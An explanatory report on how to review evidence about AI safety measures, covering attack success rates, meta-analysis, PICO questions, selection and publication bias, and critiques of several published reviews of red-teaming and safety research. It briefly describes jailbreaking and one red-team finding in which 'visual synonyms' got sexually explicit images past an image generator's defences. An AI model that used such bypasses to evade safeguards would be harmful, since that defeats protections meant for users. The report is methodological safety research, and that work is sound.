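# Reviewing the Evidence on AI Safety Measures: Selection Bias and Conditional Effects

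## What does a review of AI safety measures try to find out?

AI developers use many measures to keep their systems from producing harmful output or acting against instructions. They train models to refuse certain requests, pay people to attack the models before release, filter inputs and outputs, and monitor how customers use the product after release. Researchers study these measures one at a time, usually on a few models and with a few kinds of attack, so a single study rarely settles whether a measure works. Evidence synthesis combines the results of many studies to answer one question, and a review is the document that reports the answer. Most of the methods come from medicine and the social sciences, where people have long had to decide which treatments and programmes to pay for.

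Safety fine-tuning and red-teaming are among the best-known AI safety measures, but they are different kinds of measure, and a reviewer who misses the difference will ask the wrong question about one of them.

### Safety fine-tuning, red-teaming and attack success rate

A language model first learns by predicting text from a very large collection of writing. After this stage, it may continue a dangerous request as readily as a harmless one. Safety fine-tuning is further training meant to make the model refuse harmful requests or otherwise behave as its developer intends. It produces a different model by adjusting the weights, the numbers that determine the model's output. In the simplest version, the developer collects requests, pairs them with the responses it wants, including refusals, and trains the model until those responses become more likely. In another common version, people or other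 models rate competing responses, and the training makes higher-rated responses more likely.

Red-teaming means deliberately trying to make an AI system misbehave to find its weaknesses. The term began in military war games and was used in cybersecurity before AI developers adopted it, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University that held a workshop on AI testing in December 2024. In a typical exercise, the testers learn what the model is not supposed to do, then try one prompt after another to get it to do that. Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems*, distinguish manual exercises, in which people write the attacks, from automated ones, in which a model or a template generates them, and note that developers often mix the two. The testers may be the company's own staff or outsiders, and they need not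 be experts. Schwartz, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025), in *Reality Check*, describe public exercises whose participants look for failures that specialists might not think of, for instance in other languages or cultures.

"Red-teaming" has no settled definition. CSET's participants generally agreed that it involves adversarial methods, though some practitioners dispute even that. People often use the term interchangeably with "capability elicitation", which means testing a system to learn what it can do. As a result, reviewers may find that two papers with "red-teaming" in the title describe quite different activities, and a search for the word will miss papers that describe the same activity under another name.

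The usual outcome in both literatures is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of attempts that produced the unwanted behaviour. If testers send a model 200 harmful requests and get what they asked for in 30 responses, the ASR is 30/200, or 15%. A judge, which may be a person, a program or another model, decides which responses count as successes. Some studies instead report the share of attack goals achieved, which is one of several reasons two rates may not be comparable.

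### The forms a review can take

*A typology of reviews* (Grant and Booth, 2009) describes 14 types of review, and CAUL OER Collective's *Different types of reviews* reports a count of 48, in seven families. Five forms are enough for most purposes in this report, and the main question about each is how its authors found and selected their studies.

In a **narrative review**, the authors choose and weigh studies by judgement, without a procedure that others could repeat. They may record their searches, but a library guide from St. Catherine University says the search does not have to be systematic or comprehensive. Covidence's *A Typology of Reviews* (2022) describes both the search and the selection as open to bias. Such a review can explain a field to a newcomer or argue for an idea. The closely related critical review, as described in Clarkson University's *Types of Literature Reviews*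 (2020), concentrates on the most significant work and typically ends in a hypothesis or a model. A narrative review cannot support a claim about the balance of the evidence ("most studies find..."), because readers cannot know what the authors left out.

A **scoping review** starts from a broad question and uses a comprehensive search to map what research exists and where the gaps are. According to Covidence, this takes months to years. Reviewers might find that hardly anyone has tested a certain defence on models that operate software tools, but they could not tell from the map alone that the defence works, however many studies they found.

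A **systematic review** addresses a narrower question, and its reviewers state their search, inclusion rules and appraisal so that others can repeat them. The University of Bern's *Other types* quotes a definition from Cochrane, an international organisation that produces reviews of health care, in which reviewers try to identify, appraise and synthesise all the empirical evidence that meets criteria they fixed beforehand. This is the type of review that can support a conclusion about whether a measure works. If the studies are weak, the conclusion is weak too, and if nobody has run a relevant study, an honest review will include no studies.

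A **rapid evidence scan**, or rapid review, leaves out or shortens parts of that procedure to save time. *Meeting the review family* (Sutton, Clowes and colleagues, 2019) treats these departures from the systematic template as what distinguishes rapid reviews, and Duke University Libraries recommend them for issues that need a quick decision. They are useful in AI safety because a model may be out of date before a two-year review of it appears. Their conclusions must remain provisional, since a shortened search may have missed a study that would have changed them.

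**Meta-analysis** is a statistical technique, which reviewers may or may not use within a systematic review. Deeks, Higgins and colleagues (2026), in *Analysing data and undertaking meta-analyses*, explain it as a calculation in two stages. The reviewers first express each study's result on the same scale, as an effect Y. They then take a weighted average:

pooled effect = Σ(Yᵢ × Wᵢ) / ΣWᵢ

In the common inverse-variance method, the weight Wᵢ is 1/SEᵢ², where SEᵢ is the standard error of study i, a measure of its imprecision. In an invented example, one study of safety fine-tuning found that ASR fell by 40 percentage points, with a standard error of 10, and another found a fall of 10 points, with a standard error of 5. The weights are 0.01 and 0.04, so the pooled fall is (0.01 × 40 + 0.04 × 10)/0.05 = 16 points, which is closer to the more precise study's result.

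Pooling can give a more precise estimate than any single study and can help show whether an apparent conflict between studies is more than chance, but it can also mislead badly. Deeks and colleagues head the first section of their chapter "Do not start here!" because the formula will return a number even if the studies do not belong together or the reviewers missed some of them. Sixteen points is the correct average of those two results, but it may not describe any model that has been built.

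### From "does it work?" to a question with an answer

"Does safety fine-tuning work?" has no answer as it stands. It leaves open which models, which attackers, what the alternative was and what would count as working. Thomas, Kneale and colleagues (2024), in *Determining the scope of the review and the questions it will address*, a chapter of Cochrane's handbook, set out the usual remedy, which is to specify a population, an intervention, a comparison and an outcome (PICO for short) before looking for studies. In medicine the population consists of patients. For AI the scheme needs some adaptation, and it might come out like this:

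| | Safety fine-tuning | Red-teaming |
|---|---|---|
| Population | Chat models of a stated type and size, under attack from users who want harmful instructions | Developers preparing to release such a model |
| Intervention | Further training on refusals, by a stated method and in a stated amount | An exercise of stated scope, with the findings passed to the developer before release |
| Comparison | The same model without that training | The same release process without the exercise |
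| Outcome | ASR under stated attacks; refusals of harmless requests | Harmful behaviour by the released system; costs and side effects of the exercise |

Reviewers need to define the comparison carefully. Thomas and colleagues cite a review of programmes to help pregnant women stop smoking. Ordinary care had improved so much over the years that "usual care" in the recent trials matched the special programme in the older ones, and the reviewers had to allow for this in the analysis. Safety fine-tuning raises the same difficulty. Two studies of refusal training may both compare it with "the baseline", even though one starts from a raw model and the other from a model that has already had several rounds of such training.

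The outcome row has two entries for fine-tuning because a model that refuses every request has an attack success rate of zero but is useless. Cochrane requires its reviewers to consider important adverse effects because a summary of benefits alone is one-sided.

Thomas and colleagues also distinguish the PICO that reviewers plan from the PICO of the studies they find. Reviewers may plan to cover every kind of attacker but find only studies that used automated attacks on small, freely downloadable models. Their conclusions then apply only to those attacks and those models, even if the review's title is broader. In the same chapter, Thomas and colleagues warn that reviewers could choose a narrow scope to produce the result they want.

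### A treatment and a test

The population row of the table lists models for fine-tuning and developers for red-teaming, because fine-tuning changes the model, while red-teaming leaves the weights unchanged and helps only if people act on the findings. In medical terms, fine-tuning is a treatment and red-teaming is a diagnostic test. CSET, borrowing terms from cybersecurity, similarly says that red-teaming "does not improve security, it only attempts to measure it".

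Ferrante di Ruffano, Hyde and colleagues (2012), in *Assessing the value of diagnostic tests*, describe five steps through which a medical test can benefit a patient: someone administers the test, a doctor considers the result, weighs it with other evidence to reach a diagnosis, picks a treatment, and carries it out. A failure at any step can cancel the benefit. They describe a trial of PET scanning in patients with lung cancer who were due for surgical assessment. The scans identified patients whom surgery could not help because the disease had spread incurably within the chest. But the scans did not reduce the number of patients who had their chests opened, because the surgeons still preferred to confirm the results by the standard operation. Without a record of what the doctors did with the results, the trialists could not have told that the scans were informative even though the patients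 were no better off.

Ahmad and colleagues report that red-teamers working on OpenAI's DALL-E image generators found a class of "visual synonyms" that got sexually explicit images past the existing defences. OpenAI then strengthened the defences before deploying the system. The red team showed where stronger defences were needed, and those defences provided the protection. This is a developer's account of its own practice, with no figure for how much the risk fell and no comparable release without red-teaming. It shows that red-teaming can lead to repairs, but not how often it does.

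Reviewers of red-teaming can therefore ask either of two questions, and they have to say which. JBI, an organisation that publishes guidance on evidence reviews, makes the same distinction in medicine. It has separate methods for reviewing a test's accuracy, but it counts reviews of whether testing improves outcomes as reviews of effectiveness, which should use the methods for treatments.

Reviewers can treat red-teaming as a measurement and ask how well it finds a model's weaknesses. Medical researchers judge a new test by its sensitivity (the share of people with a condition whom it flags) and specificity (the share of people without the condition whom it clears), which they measure by comparing it with the best available test. No such reference exists for AI models, since nobody has a complete list of any model's weaknesses. Researchers could plant known flaws in a model and count how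 many the red team finds, but this resembles a medical study that draws people known to be ill and people known to be well from separate groups, a design that JBI warns generally exaggerates a test's accuracy. A red-team report that lists no weaknesses also proves little because, as CSET says, red-teaming can show that a weakness exists but cannot guarantee that none does.

A low ASR is a good result for safety fine-tuning, but in red-teaming a high ASR, such as 60%, reflects badly on the model and may reflect well on the testers. Reviewers who put all "AI safety measures" in one table and ranked them by ASR would therefore score some of them in the wrong direction. Red-teaming also often supplies the figures researchers use to judge fine-tuning. CSET suggests that an exercise meant to test a model's defences should perhaps always include an undefended version for comparison, which would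 make red-teaming the method of measurement in a study of those defences.

Reviewers who treat red-teaming as a step in a process want to know whether systems released after it are safer than they would otherwise have been. This is harder to study. Ferrante di Ruffano and colleagues note that trials of medical tests often need samples several orders of magnitude larger than trials of treatments do. *Additional Patient Outcomes and Pathways in Evaluations of Testing*, a white paper for the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality, gives as one reason that a new test changes treatment only for patients whose result differs from what the old test would have shown. Similarly, red-teaming can make a difference only where it finds something the developer did not already know, and there are few frontier developers to study. Reviewers will mostly have to combine evidence on each step of the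 process.

Reviewers should also look for effects that don't come about through the developer's decisions. The white paper cites a study of bowel cancer screening in which the screened group exercised less than the unscreened group, apparently because a clear result had reassured them. CSET describes a similar hazard, in which people hear "we will red-team this model for safety" as a promise that the model will be safe. The testing itself can also cause harm. Ahmad and colleagues list psychological strain on testers and the risk that a newly discovered attack reaches people who will use it.

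Reviewers can ask the right question and still reach the wrong conclusion because of the studies they include. Suppose there are ten equally sound studies of one fine-tuning method, and five found a large fall in ASR while the other five found almost none. Reviewers who include the five favourable studies and only one of the others will report a success, even if they describe all six accurately. This error is called selection bias, and it arises when the studies in a review differ systematically from the full set of relevant studies.

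A verdict can also be wrong if reviewers report a result without the condition it depended on. In the review of smoking programmes for pregnant women, the same programme's effects varied from place to place, depending on whether its materials suited the local culture, so a verdict of "it works" would have misled some of the clinics that relied on it. "Red-teaming makes AI systems safer" also leaves out a condition if the evidence comes only from developers who fixed the problems testers found.

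## How have reviews of AI safety measures been carried out so far?

Readers can catch errors of this kind only if reviewers explain how they found their studies, which ones they left out and how they reached their conclusions. Reviews of AI safety work published since 2024 vary widely in how much of this information they include. Three of those discussed here are self-described systematic reviews, but their authors followed quite different procedures.

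### Maps and verdicts

Most of these reviews survey the work in a field. *AI Safety for Everyone* (Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh, 2025) describes which risks peer-reviewed safety research addresses and what remedies it proposes. *SafetyPrompts* (Röttger, Pernisi and colleagues, 2025) catalogues open datasets for testing language models or making them safer. *Mapping AI Risk Mitigations* (Saeri, Lloyd George and colleagues, 2025) collects and categorizes the actions that governments, standards bodies and researchers recommend for reducing AI risks.

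None of these teams tried to find out how well the measures work, and Saeri and colleagues say that they did not evaluate the effectiveness or cost of the actions they list. This is not a fault, because the reviews answer other questions. For example, Röttger and colleagues show that there is an open safety dataset devoted to Hindi alone. For a reader who wants to know whether one exists, an estimate of how much safer it makes a model would not improve that answer.

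People can still misread a map. In the mitigation scan, 12 of the 13 documents recommend testing and auditing, which shows that their writers think testing works, or at least think they ought to recommend it. A manager might mistake this count for evidence that testing works.

Two reviews of red-teaming go beyond mapping the research and judge the practice. Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, in *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (2024), asked whether red-teaming deserves the trust that companies and regulators place in it. Srivastava, Janardhan and Jauhari, in *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security* (2026), conclude that automated red-teaming "consistently uncovers vulnerabilities invisible to manual or static evaluations". Unlike a map of the research, a claim about how well a measure works needs support from comparisons and from studies whose quality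 has been appraised.

### Where the reviewers looked

Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh ran the most conventional search. They followed Kitchenham and Charters' guidelines for systematic reviews in software engineering, and searched Web of Science and Scopus, two large indexes of mostly peer-reviewed work. A paper matched if its title, abstract or keywords contained a term for AI or machine learning, a word beginning with "safe", "robust" or "align", and a word for some stage of a system's life, such as "design", "train" or "delete". They closed the search on 1 November 2023 and had 2,666 papers after removing duplicates. To reach work outside the indexes, they also followed citations from eleven influential papers, a method called snowball sampling, and found another 117.

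The review includes its search query, so readers can see what kinds of papers it would tend to find. The search word "robust" is a standard term in statistics for methods that cope with messy data. This probably explains part of why the largest group of included papers deals with noise and outliers.

The choice of databases also affects what a review finds. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh acknowledge that their search largely missed preprints (papers posted online before peer review) and left out forums such as LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum. They use their results to argue that AI safety covers much more than existential risk, the danger that AI wipes out humanity or permanently ruins its prospects. They are surely right about the peer-reviewed literature. But people who worry about existential risk do much of their writing on those forums, so readers cannot tell from the review what share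 of all AI safety work concerns that risk.

Röttger and colleagues rejected keyword searching because combinations such as "language model", "safety" and "dataset" returned thousands of results on Google Scholar and still missed relevant datasets whose authors never used the word "safety", such as collections of toxic conversations. Instead, in January 2024 they put a first list of 44 datasets on a public website, advertised it on Twitter and Reddit, and added 51 more from the suggestions they received. They then found another 49 by following the references in the papers behind those 95 datasets, for a total of 144.

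Nobody could repeat this procedure exactly, since a second appeal on social media would reach different people, but it seems to have worked much better than relying on what experts already know. According to the team's yearly counts, 85 of the 144 datasets had appeared by the end of 2023. The team drew its first list from earlier work and its own knowledge of the field, and that list can have contained at most 44 of those 85, or about half. Reviewers who write a narrative review from memory may miss a similar share without finding out.

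Saeri and colleagues used purposive sampling, choosing documents they considered foundational and widely discussed. They started from an initial set, searched its references, and looked for work by prominent authors and organisations. This gave them 13 English-language documents from 2023 to 2025. They call the exercise a rapid evidence scan and list the lack of a systematic search among its limitations. An earlier version, the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Mapping AI Risk Mitigations* (2025), included a plan to follow the scan with a full systematic review that would add peer-reviewed papers and expert consultation.

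Feffer and colleagues carried out two searches. To learn what companies do, they searched public reports and news stories and found six red-teaming exercises, which covered Microsoft's Bing Chat, OpenAI's GPT-4, DeepMind's Gopher, two versions of Anthropic's Claude, and several models that the public attacked at DEF CON, a hacker convention. To find research papers, they searched arXiv (the main preprint repository for AI), Google Scholar and three other collections for variants of "red-teaming" and "jailbreak", the usual name for a prompt that gets a model to ignore its safety training. They also followed references and added papers they already knew, for a total of 104. In describing their method, they do not report how many records the search returned or how many they rejected, so readers cannot judge whether the 104 papers are nearly all of the relevant research or a small part of it.

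The search by Srivastava and colleagues appears more rigorous, but its query can match papers that have nothing to do with red-teaming. They say they followed PRISMA, a reporting guideline for systematic reviews, and they searched five databases and printed their full query for one of them, Scopus. That query joins 19 terms with "or", and one is simply "automated", so it would match any open-access computer science paper in English from 2022 to 2025 with that word in its abstract. The only term containing "red teaming" is "red teaming framework". These terms probably explain why CIFAR, MNIST and ImageNet, three image datasets used to train classifiers, turned up so often that Srivastava and colleagues describe them, while conceding that they are not directly associated with red-teaming.

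The five databases returned about 1.34 million records, 1.25 million of them from Google Scholar. Srivastava and colleagues kept what they call the "top" 4,340, in batches of 500 to 1,000 per database, but they do not explain how the records were ranked. They also chart publications per year (376 in 2022, 569 in 2023, 2,043 in 2024 and 1,352 in 2025) and take the rise as a sign of growing interest in automated red-teaming. Those four figures add up to 4,340, so the chart seems to cover only the records they kept, not the whole field. Interest in the subject may well have grown, but the growth can't be measured from only the records that each database listed first.

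The review team could not use data from arXiv, and they note that papers there have not gone through peer review. Yet many of the works they discuss appear in their reference list as arXiv preprints. These may have come from Google Scholar, which also indexes arXiv, or the team may have added them by hand. It would be good to know which, because nobody can check how papers were selected if they entered a review outside its stated search.

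### Choosing and checking

After the search, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh excluded papers that were not mainly about AI, papers whose stated motivation did not include a clear need for safe AI, and papers too specific to one application to teach anything general. They applied these rules to titles and abstracts and then to full texts, and kept 383 papers, about one in seven. The rule about motivation leaves a lot to judgement, since two sensible people could easily disagree about whether someone who built a noise-resistant classifier was motivated by safety.

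In medical reviews, two people usually judge each candidate study independently, so that one person's mistake or preference does not decide the outcome. Röttger and colleagues had two authors review every dataset and published a list of the datasets they excluded, with reasons. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh do not say whether both of them judged each paper. They acknowledge that labelling the papers by topic will have introduced some bias, but they think the effect is minimal because there were 383 papers. A large number of papers evens out random mistakes, but it does not correct for any habit the annotators share, such as putting borderline papers in a certain category.

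Saeri and colleagues screened documents informally as a team, chose 13, and extracted every recommended action from them. They had hoped to use language models for much of the extraction. The MIT AI Risk Initiative reported in July 2025 that, partway through, the team found the models sometimes missed actions, merged several into one, or added actions that were not in the documents. The researchers then checked the extractions against the documents by hand. Reviewers in other fields are also trying language models for this work, but few report the failures as openly.

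The table compares these five reviews. It includes a row for registered protocols, which are plans that reviewers publish before they start so readers can spot later changes.

| | Feffer and colleagues | Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh | Röttger and colleagues | Saeri and colleagues | Srivastava and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Material | 6 exercises and 104 papers | 383 papers | 144 datasets | 13 documents | 4,340 records before final selection |
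| Registered protocol | None mentioned | None mentioned | None mentioned | None mentioned | None mentioned |
| Preprints and company reports | Searched both | Mostly outside the search | Eligible if the data are public | Found some preprints through references and known authors | Did not search arXiv, but cite many preprints |
| Two people judged each candidate | Not stated | Not stated | Yes | Informal screening by the team | Not stated |
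| Risk-of-bias appraisal | None described | Not needed for a map | Not needed for a map | Not needed for a map | None described |
| Effect sizes | None | Not needed for a map | Not needed for a map | Not needed for a map | Quoted from single studies, not combined |
| Graded certainty | None described | Not needed for a map | Not needed for a map | Not needed for a map | None described |

### Judging the quality of the studies

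To appraise a study, reviewers ask how its design or reporting might have distorted its result. The teams in the table that mention quality tend to rely on peer review. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh say their focus on peer-reviewed work ensures a standard of quality, and Srivastava and colleagues expect preprints to reach journals later "in relatively better shape".

Peer review is a poor substitute for appraisal. Referees decide whether a paper is good enough to publish. Someone reviewing the evidence on a defence needs to know narrower things, such as whether the researchers tested it against attacks designed to defeat it or only against old ones, and a publishable paper may not show this.

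In *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) come closer to an appraisal, though they assess safety tests rather than the studies that use them. Their scoping review covers 210 safety benchmarks, the standard tests from which researchers often take attack success rates and similar figures. They coded each benchmark for the risks it covers, how it quantifies risk, and how its scores relate to real-world harm.

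A review of 210 safety benchmarks found that 166 rely solely or mainly on the proportion of passes and failures. On such a test, a rude reply can count as much as instructions for a weapon. Only 36 distinguish levels of severity, and designers gave a principled reason for their chosen levels in just 14 of those. In 143 benchmarks, the tester sends the model a single isolated message, although people who want something harmful from a chatbot can keep the conversation going.

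If most of the available studies of safety fine-tuning measured outcomes with benchmarks like these, a review of those studies will have the same weaknesses, however carefully the reviewers search. Reviewers will also have to appraise each study separately, because researchers can misuse a sound benchmark, for example by testing a model that was trained on the questions.

Yu and colleagues sorted benchmarks by whether people are aware of a risk and whether they understand it. They placed 170 under risks that people both know about and understand, and only two under "unknown unknowns", though it is hard to see how anyone could recognise a test for a risk nobody has thought of. They advise readers to treat the counts as indicative trends, which seems right given how much judgement the coding took.

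They did publish their working, which allows others to correct it. In one example, they multiply the rate at which Claude 3 Haiku, a model from Anthropic, fails to refuse requests in a harmful category by how common that category is in real conversations. The main text assigns the largest result, about 0.0115, to violence and extremism. The figures in the appendix show that it belongs to sexual content:

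(1 − 0.806) × 0.0593 ≈ 0.0115

For violence and extremism, the calculation is (1 − 0.848) × 0.0079, or about 0.0012. The error doesn't affect the paper's argument that similar refusal rates can hide very different amounts of exposure. Readers could not have found the error if the paper had reported only its results.

### From the collected material to a conclusion

The conclusions of evidence maps are mostly based on counts, which depend on the inclusion rules. Röttger and colleagues found that 112 of their 144 datasets serve only to evaluate models, while six contain examples of good behaviour made specifically for training. They infer that researchers do much more work on evaluating safety than on improving it. That may be true, but they included only datasets that anyone can download. Companies that fine-tune their models for safety have good commercial reasons to keep their training data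 private, so the count supports little beyond a conclusion about open datasets.

The totals in the mitigation scan need similar care. Saeri and colleagues extracted 831 actions from 13 documents, but 373 of them (45%) came from just two, one by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology and the other by a British government department. Documents with long lists therefore weigh heavily in the totals, while SB 1047, a Californian bill, contributed only ten actions. The team assigned 127 actions to testing and auditing, which includes red-teaming, and nine to "model alignment", the nearest category to safety fine-tuning. They warn that these frequencies need not reflect importance or adoption. The counts also depend on how finely each document divides a measure, since one could list testing as twenty steps and fine-tuning as a single item.

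One of the 13 documents is the *International AI Safety Report 2025*, in which Yoshua Bengio and a large group of other experts survey research on AI risks and safeguards. The scan lists 26 actions from it. The database records a name and a description for each action but has no field for the evidence behind it, so it leaves out anything the experts concluded about how well a safeguard works.

Feffer and colleagues asked the same questions about each exercise and paper, such as who did the testing, what resources they had and what happened to the findings. In all six exercises, the testers found problematic behaviour, including some that more systematic methods seemed to have missed, and no developer decided against releasing the model. Developers published examples of the findings in only half of the cases, and only one released its complete record, a set of 38,961 attacks. Feffer and colleagues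 often could not tell whether anyone had adequately fixed the problems, so the six cases provide little evidence about whether red-teaming made the released systems safer.

Feffer and colleagues conclude that red-teaming may be a useful umbrella term for many kinds of testing, but that offering it as the answer to every risk verges on "security theater", a show of protection that protects little. Their six cases are enough to support what they say about variety and disclosure. For example, two of the exercises lasted six or seven months, while hired or volunteer testers in others spent 30 to 50 minutes on a task, so the term covers very different amounts of scrutiny. Feffer and colleagues acknowledge that they did not choose a representative sample and that companies may do more in private than they disclose, so the cases cannot show how often red-teaming succeeds. All six also involve models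 from 2023 or earlier, so they are best read as a record of early practice.

Feffer and colleagues sorted the 104 papers by whether people broadly agree that the risk in question is a harm, as with leaks of private data, or disagree about it, as with hate speech. Disputed risks were the sole subject of 69 papers and agreed ones of 19, and the team concludes that disputed risks have received "undue effort". The counts show where researchers spent their time, but they can't on their own show that the effort was undue, because that depends on how much damage each kind of risk does, which the team did not measure.

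Srivastava and colleagues reach their conclusions mainly by describing papers one after another and drawing lessons from them. For instance, they state that layered defences outperform single ones, citing a survey and a paper in which the developers of LlamaFirewall, a layered defence, present their own product. Srivastava and colleagues do not say how many studies compared layered with single defences, or whether any found no difference.

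They also counted how often certain terms appear in the records they collected. Words related to automation came second, with 1,224 occurrences, but "automated" was one of their search terms, which they acknowledge accounts for many of the hits. None of this supports the word "consistently" in their claim about automated red-teaming. To support it, they would have had to list the studies that compared automated and manual attacks on the same models, and report in how many of them the automated attacks found more.

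## How can the choice of studies turn mixed evidence into a one-sided verdict?

A test result can drop out at six points before a reviewer concludes that a safety measure works. *Publication Bias (The "File-Drawer Problem") in Scientific Inference* defines publication bias as occurring when a study's chance of reaching the literature depends on its results. According to the same paper, what ultimately matters is whether the results go into the combined analysis. Leaving a publicly available paper out of a review therefore affects the verdict as much as if the paper had never been posted.

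### Where results drop out

Some results are missing because nobody runs the full study. Suppose a team wants to know whether refusal training holds up against attackers who spread a harmful request over several messages. They try twenty conversations by hand, see no difference between the trained model and the untrained one, and move on to something more promising. The full study would probably have found little benefit, so its absence probably tilts the published evidence in favour of refusal training. If the team had instead run out of money before trying anything, the missing study wouldn't favour either answer.

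Researchers may also finish a study and never publish it. A paper showing that a well-known defence hardly reduces attack success on a newer model is less attractive than one presenting a new defence. Page, Sterne and colleagues (2020), in *Investigating and dealing with publication bias and other reporting biases in meta-analyses*, describe how medical researchers measured this kind of loss by taking lists of studies from ethics committees, conferences and regulators and checking which had become journal articles. Studies with positive or statistically significant results (results that chance alone would rarely produce) were more likely to be published and tended to appear sooner. In a field closer to AI safety, *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026) notes that most published studies report headline gains, while replications,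 successful or not, seldom appear.

A published study may still be incomplete. A team might test a fine-tuned model against five attacks and report only the three it resisted, or report a lower attack success rate without saying how many harmless requests the model now refuses. Page and colleagues cite a check of 67 trials in five leading medical journals, where results were missing for 42% of the outcomes the researchers had specified in advance.

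Partial reporting can change a conclusion a good deal. *Not Every Input Needs Everything* (Mai, Tran Quy and colleagues, 2026), a review of AI efficiency research, examined 2,289 reports on routing, which means sending each input to only some parts of a system or to one of several models. Among reports on methods that blend the outputs of several components, 43% of those that described how computing use changed claimed a saving. But 47% of the reports on these methods didn't mention it, so only 22% of the whole group claimed a saving. The true share may be higher, since some teams may have saved computing without reporting it.

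Search terms also exclude studies. *Bias is a Math Problem, AI Bias is a Technical Problem* (2025), a review of research on AI bias, missed a relevant paper on how text-to-image models represent South Asia because its title did not contain "bias", "harm" or "stereotype". An omission like this could skew a review in either direction, but in AI safety the search terms can also favour one answer. Searching for "jailbreak" will mostly find papers by people who broke models, while searching for "safety alignment method" will mostly find papers by people who believe they have protected them.

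Inclusion rules can remove relevant studies that the search found. If a developer reports in a technical document that its filter failed during pre-release testing, a rule that admits only peer-reviewed papers will exclude that report. *Adaptive and AI-Augmented Security Testing* (2026), a survey of software security testing, has such a rule and acknowledges that it leaves out industry reports with potentially relevant observations of systems in use. *Fairness or Fallacy?* (2026), a review of AI bias in disease detection, warns that journals and conferences favour positive results, but excludes unpublished theses and technical reports to protect the quality of its findings. The concern about quality is reasonable, but the rule limits the review to the venues it describes as selective. It would be better to include the reports and appraise their quality.

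A rule about which papers to include can have a large effect on the result. Across the 20 groups of routing methods that Mai and colleagues compared, the more often a group's papers claimed better quality, the less often they claimed lower computing cost, with a correlation of −0.54. When they kept only papers from named journals and conferences, the correlation shrank to −0.13, which could easily arise by chance.

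Finally, a reviewer can include a result in the review but leave it out of the summary. Imagine a review of red-teaming with a table of seven exercises. In four, the developer fixed what the testers found, and in three it did not. If the abstract mentions only the four, most readers will never learn about the others. McKenzie and Brennan (2024) warn in *Synthesizing and presenting findings using other methods*, a chapter of Cochrane's handbook, that reviewers who describe results study by study may give some more prominence than others without good reason.

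### How far the average moves

Let Y be a study's result, here the number of percentage points by which a measure lowers attack success. For a study that nobody ran, Y is the result it would have had. Let p(Y) be the probability that a study with that result passes all six stages and enters the review's average. Andrews and Kasy (2017), in *Identification of and correction for publication bias*, likewise treat publication as a probability that depends on a study's result.

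Write E[ ] for the average over all relevant studies, published or not. The true average is E[Y]. In the review, each result counts in proportion to its chance of getting in, so over many studies the review's average tends towards E[Y p(Y)] / E[p(Y)]. The covariance of Y and p(Y), a measure of how far they rise and fall together, is by definition

Cov(Y, p(Y)) = E[Y p(Y)] − E[Y] E[p(Y)]

Dividing both sides by E[p(Y)] gives the bias:

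E[Y p(Y)] / E[p(Y)] − E[Y] = Cov(Y, p(Y)) / E[p(Y)]

If every study has the same chance of being included, even if it is only 10%, the covariance and the bias are both zero, though including fewer studies makes the review less precise. The covariance is also zero if all the studies have the same result, because then it makes no difference which ones the reviewer sees. Selection can therefore bias a review only when the evidence is mixed. Since the number of studies does not appear in the formula, collecting more of them in the same way doesn't reduce the bias. A review of 400 studies will tend to be wrong by as much as a review of four, and its narrower margin of error will make it look more trustworthy.

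Ten equally sound studies of one measure might find that it lowers attack success by 45, 40, 35, 30, 20, 15, 10, 5, 0 and 0 points, a mean of 20. One reviewer might see only papers that present successful defences, defined here as a fall of 30 points or more, while another sees only papers that present successful attacks on the measure, defined as a fall of 10 points or less.

| | All ten studies | Successful defences only | Successful attacks only |
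|---|---|---|---|
| Results in the review | All | 45, 40, 35, 30 | 10, 5, 0, 0 |
| E[p(Y)] | 1 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| E[Y p(Y)] | 20 | 15 | 1.5 |
| Cov(Y, p(Y)) | 0 | 15 − 20 × 0.4 = 7 | 1.5 − 20 × 0.4 = −6.5 |
| Bias | 0 | 7/0.4 = 17.5 | −6.5/0.4 = −16.25 |
| Average in the review | 20 | 37.5 | 3.75 |

The measure looks ten times as effective in one review as in the other. Both reviewers copied their numbers correctly, so an editor who checked them against the original papers would find no errors.

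Selection is rarely so complete, but small preferences compound because a result has to pass every stage. Suppose a result of 30 points or more has a 90% chance of passing each of the six stages, and a smaller result has an 80% chance. Few people would notice that difference at any one stage. After all six, 53% of the larger results remain (0.9⁶) but only 26% of the smaller ones (0.8⁶), which raises the review's expected average from 20 points to about 25.

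### Attack papers and defence papers

In a typical drug trial, the researchers hope the treatment works, so reviewers mostly worry about unpublished failures. AI safety also has researchers who make their names by breaking defences. Someone who proposes a defence needs a large fall in attack success to have a paper, while someone who proposes an attack needs existing defences to fail. Both can usually choose the models, the baselines, and the attacks or defences they test against. They can do this honestly, since it is natural to stop adjusting a new attack once it works, and researchers don't have to report the versions that failed.

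Selective reviews are most likely to omit moderate results. A defence that lowers attack success by 15 points is hard to present as either a solution or a failure. In the ten-study example, neither reviewer saw the studies that found falls of 20 and 15 points, although these were closest to the true average.

Developers also have mixed incentives. A company may not want to reveal that its safety training failed, but it may also withhold a defence that works, because describing it would help attackers or competitors. Only empirical evidence can show how strongly these incentives distort the published record.

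If the reviewer reads both literatures, the two distortions nearly cancel out in the example, where the eight visible studies average 20.6, but this depends on the two kinds of paper being equally common. If there were two attack papers for every defence paper, with the same average results, the combined average would be 15. Even when the average is right, the reader gets the false impression that the measure either works very well or hardly works at all.

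### Counting studies for and against

Many reviewers count studies instead of calculating an average, writing that "most studies found a benefit" or that "three of ten studies showed an improvement". McKenzie and Brennan call this vote counting and point out that reviewers often do it without realising that it is a method with rules.

The most common rule is to count a study in favour of a measure only if its result is statistically significant. Cochrane's handbook lists this rule as unacceptable, and the ten studies show why. Suppose that attacks succeed half the time without the measure, and that each study sends 40 prompts to the model with the measure and 40 to the model without it. By the usual test, reductions in the attack success rate of 30 percentage points or more are significant and the rest are not. The vote is four in favour and six against, so "most studies found no significant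 effect". If each study had sent 100 prompts to each model and found the same percentages, the reductions of 20 and 15 points would also be significant, and the vote would be six to four in favour. The vote therefore depends mostly on how many prompts the studies used, even though the measure is equally effective in both cases.

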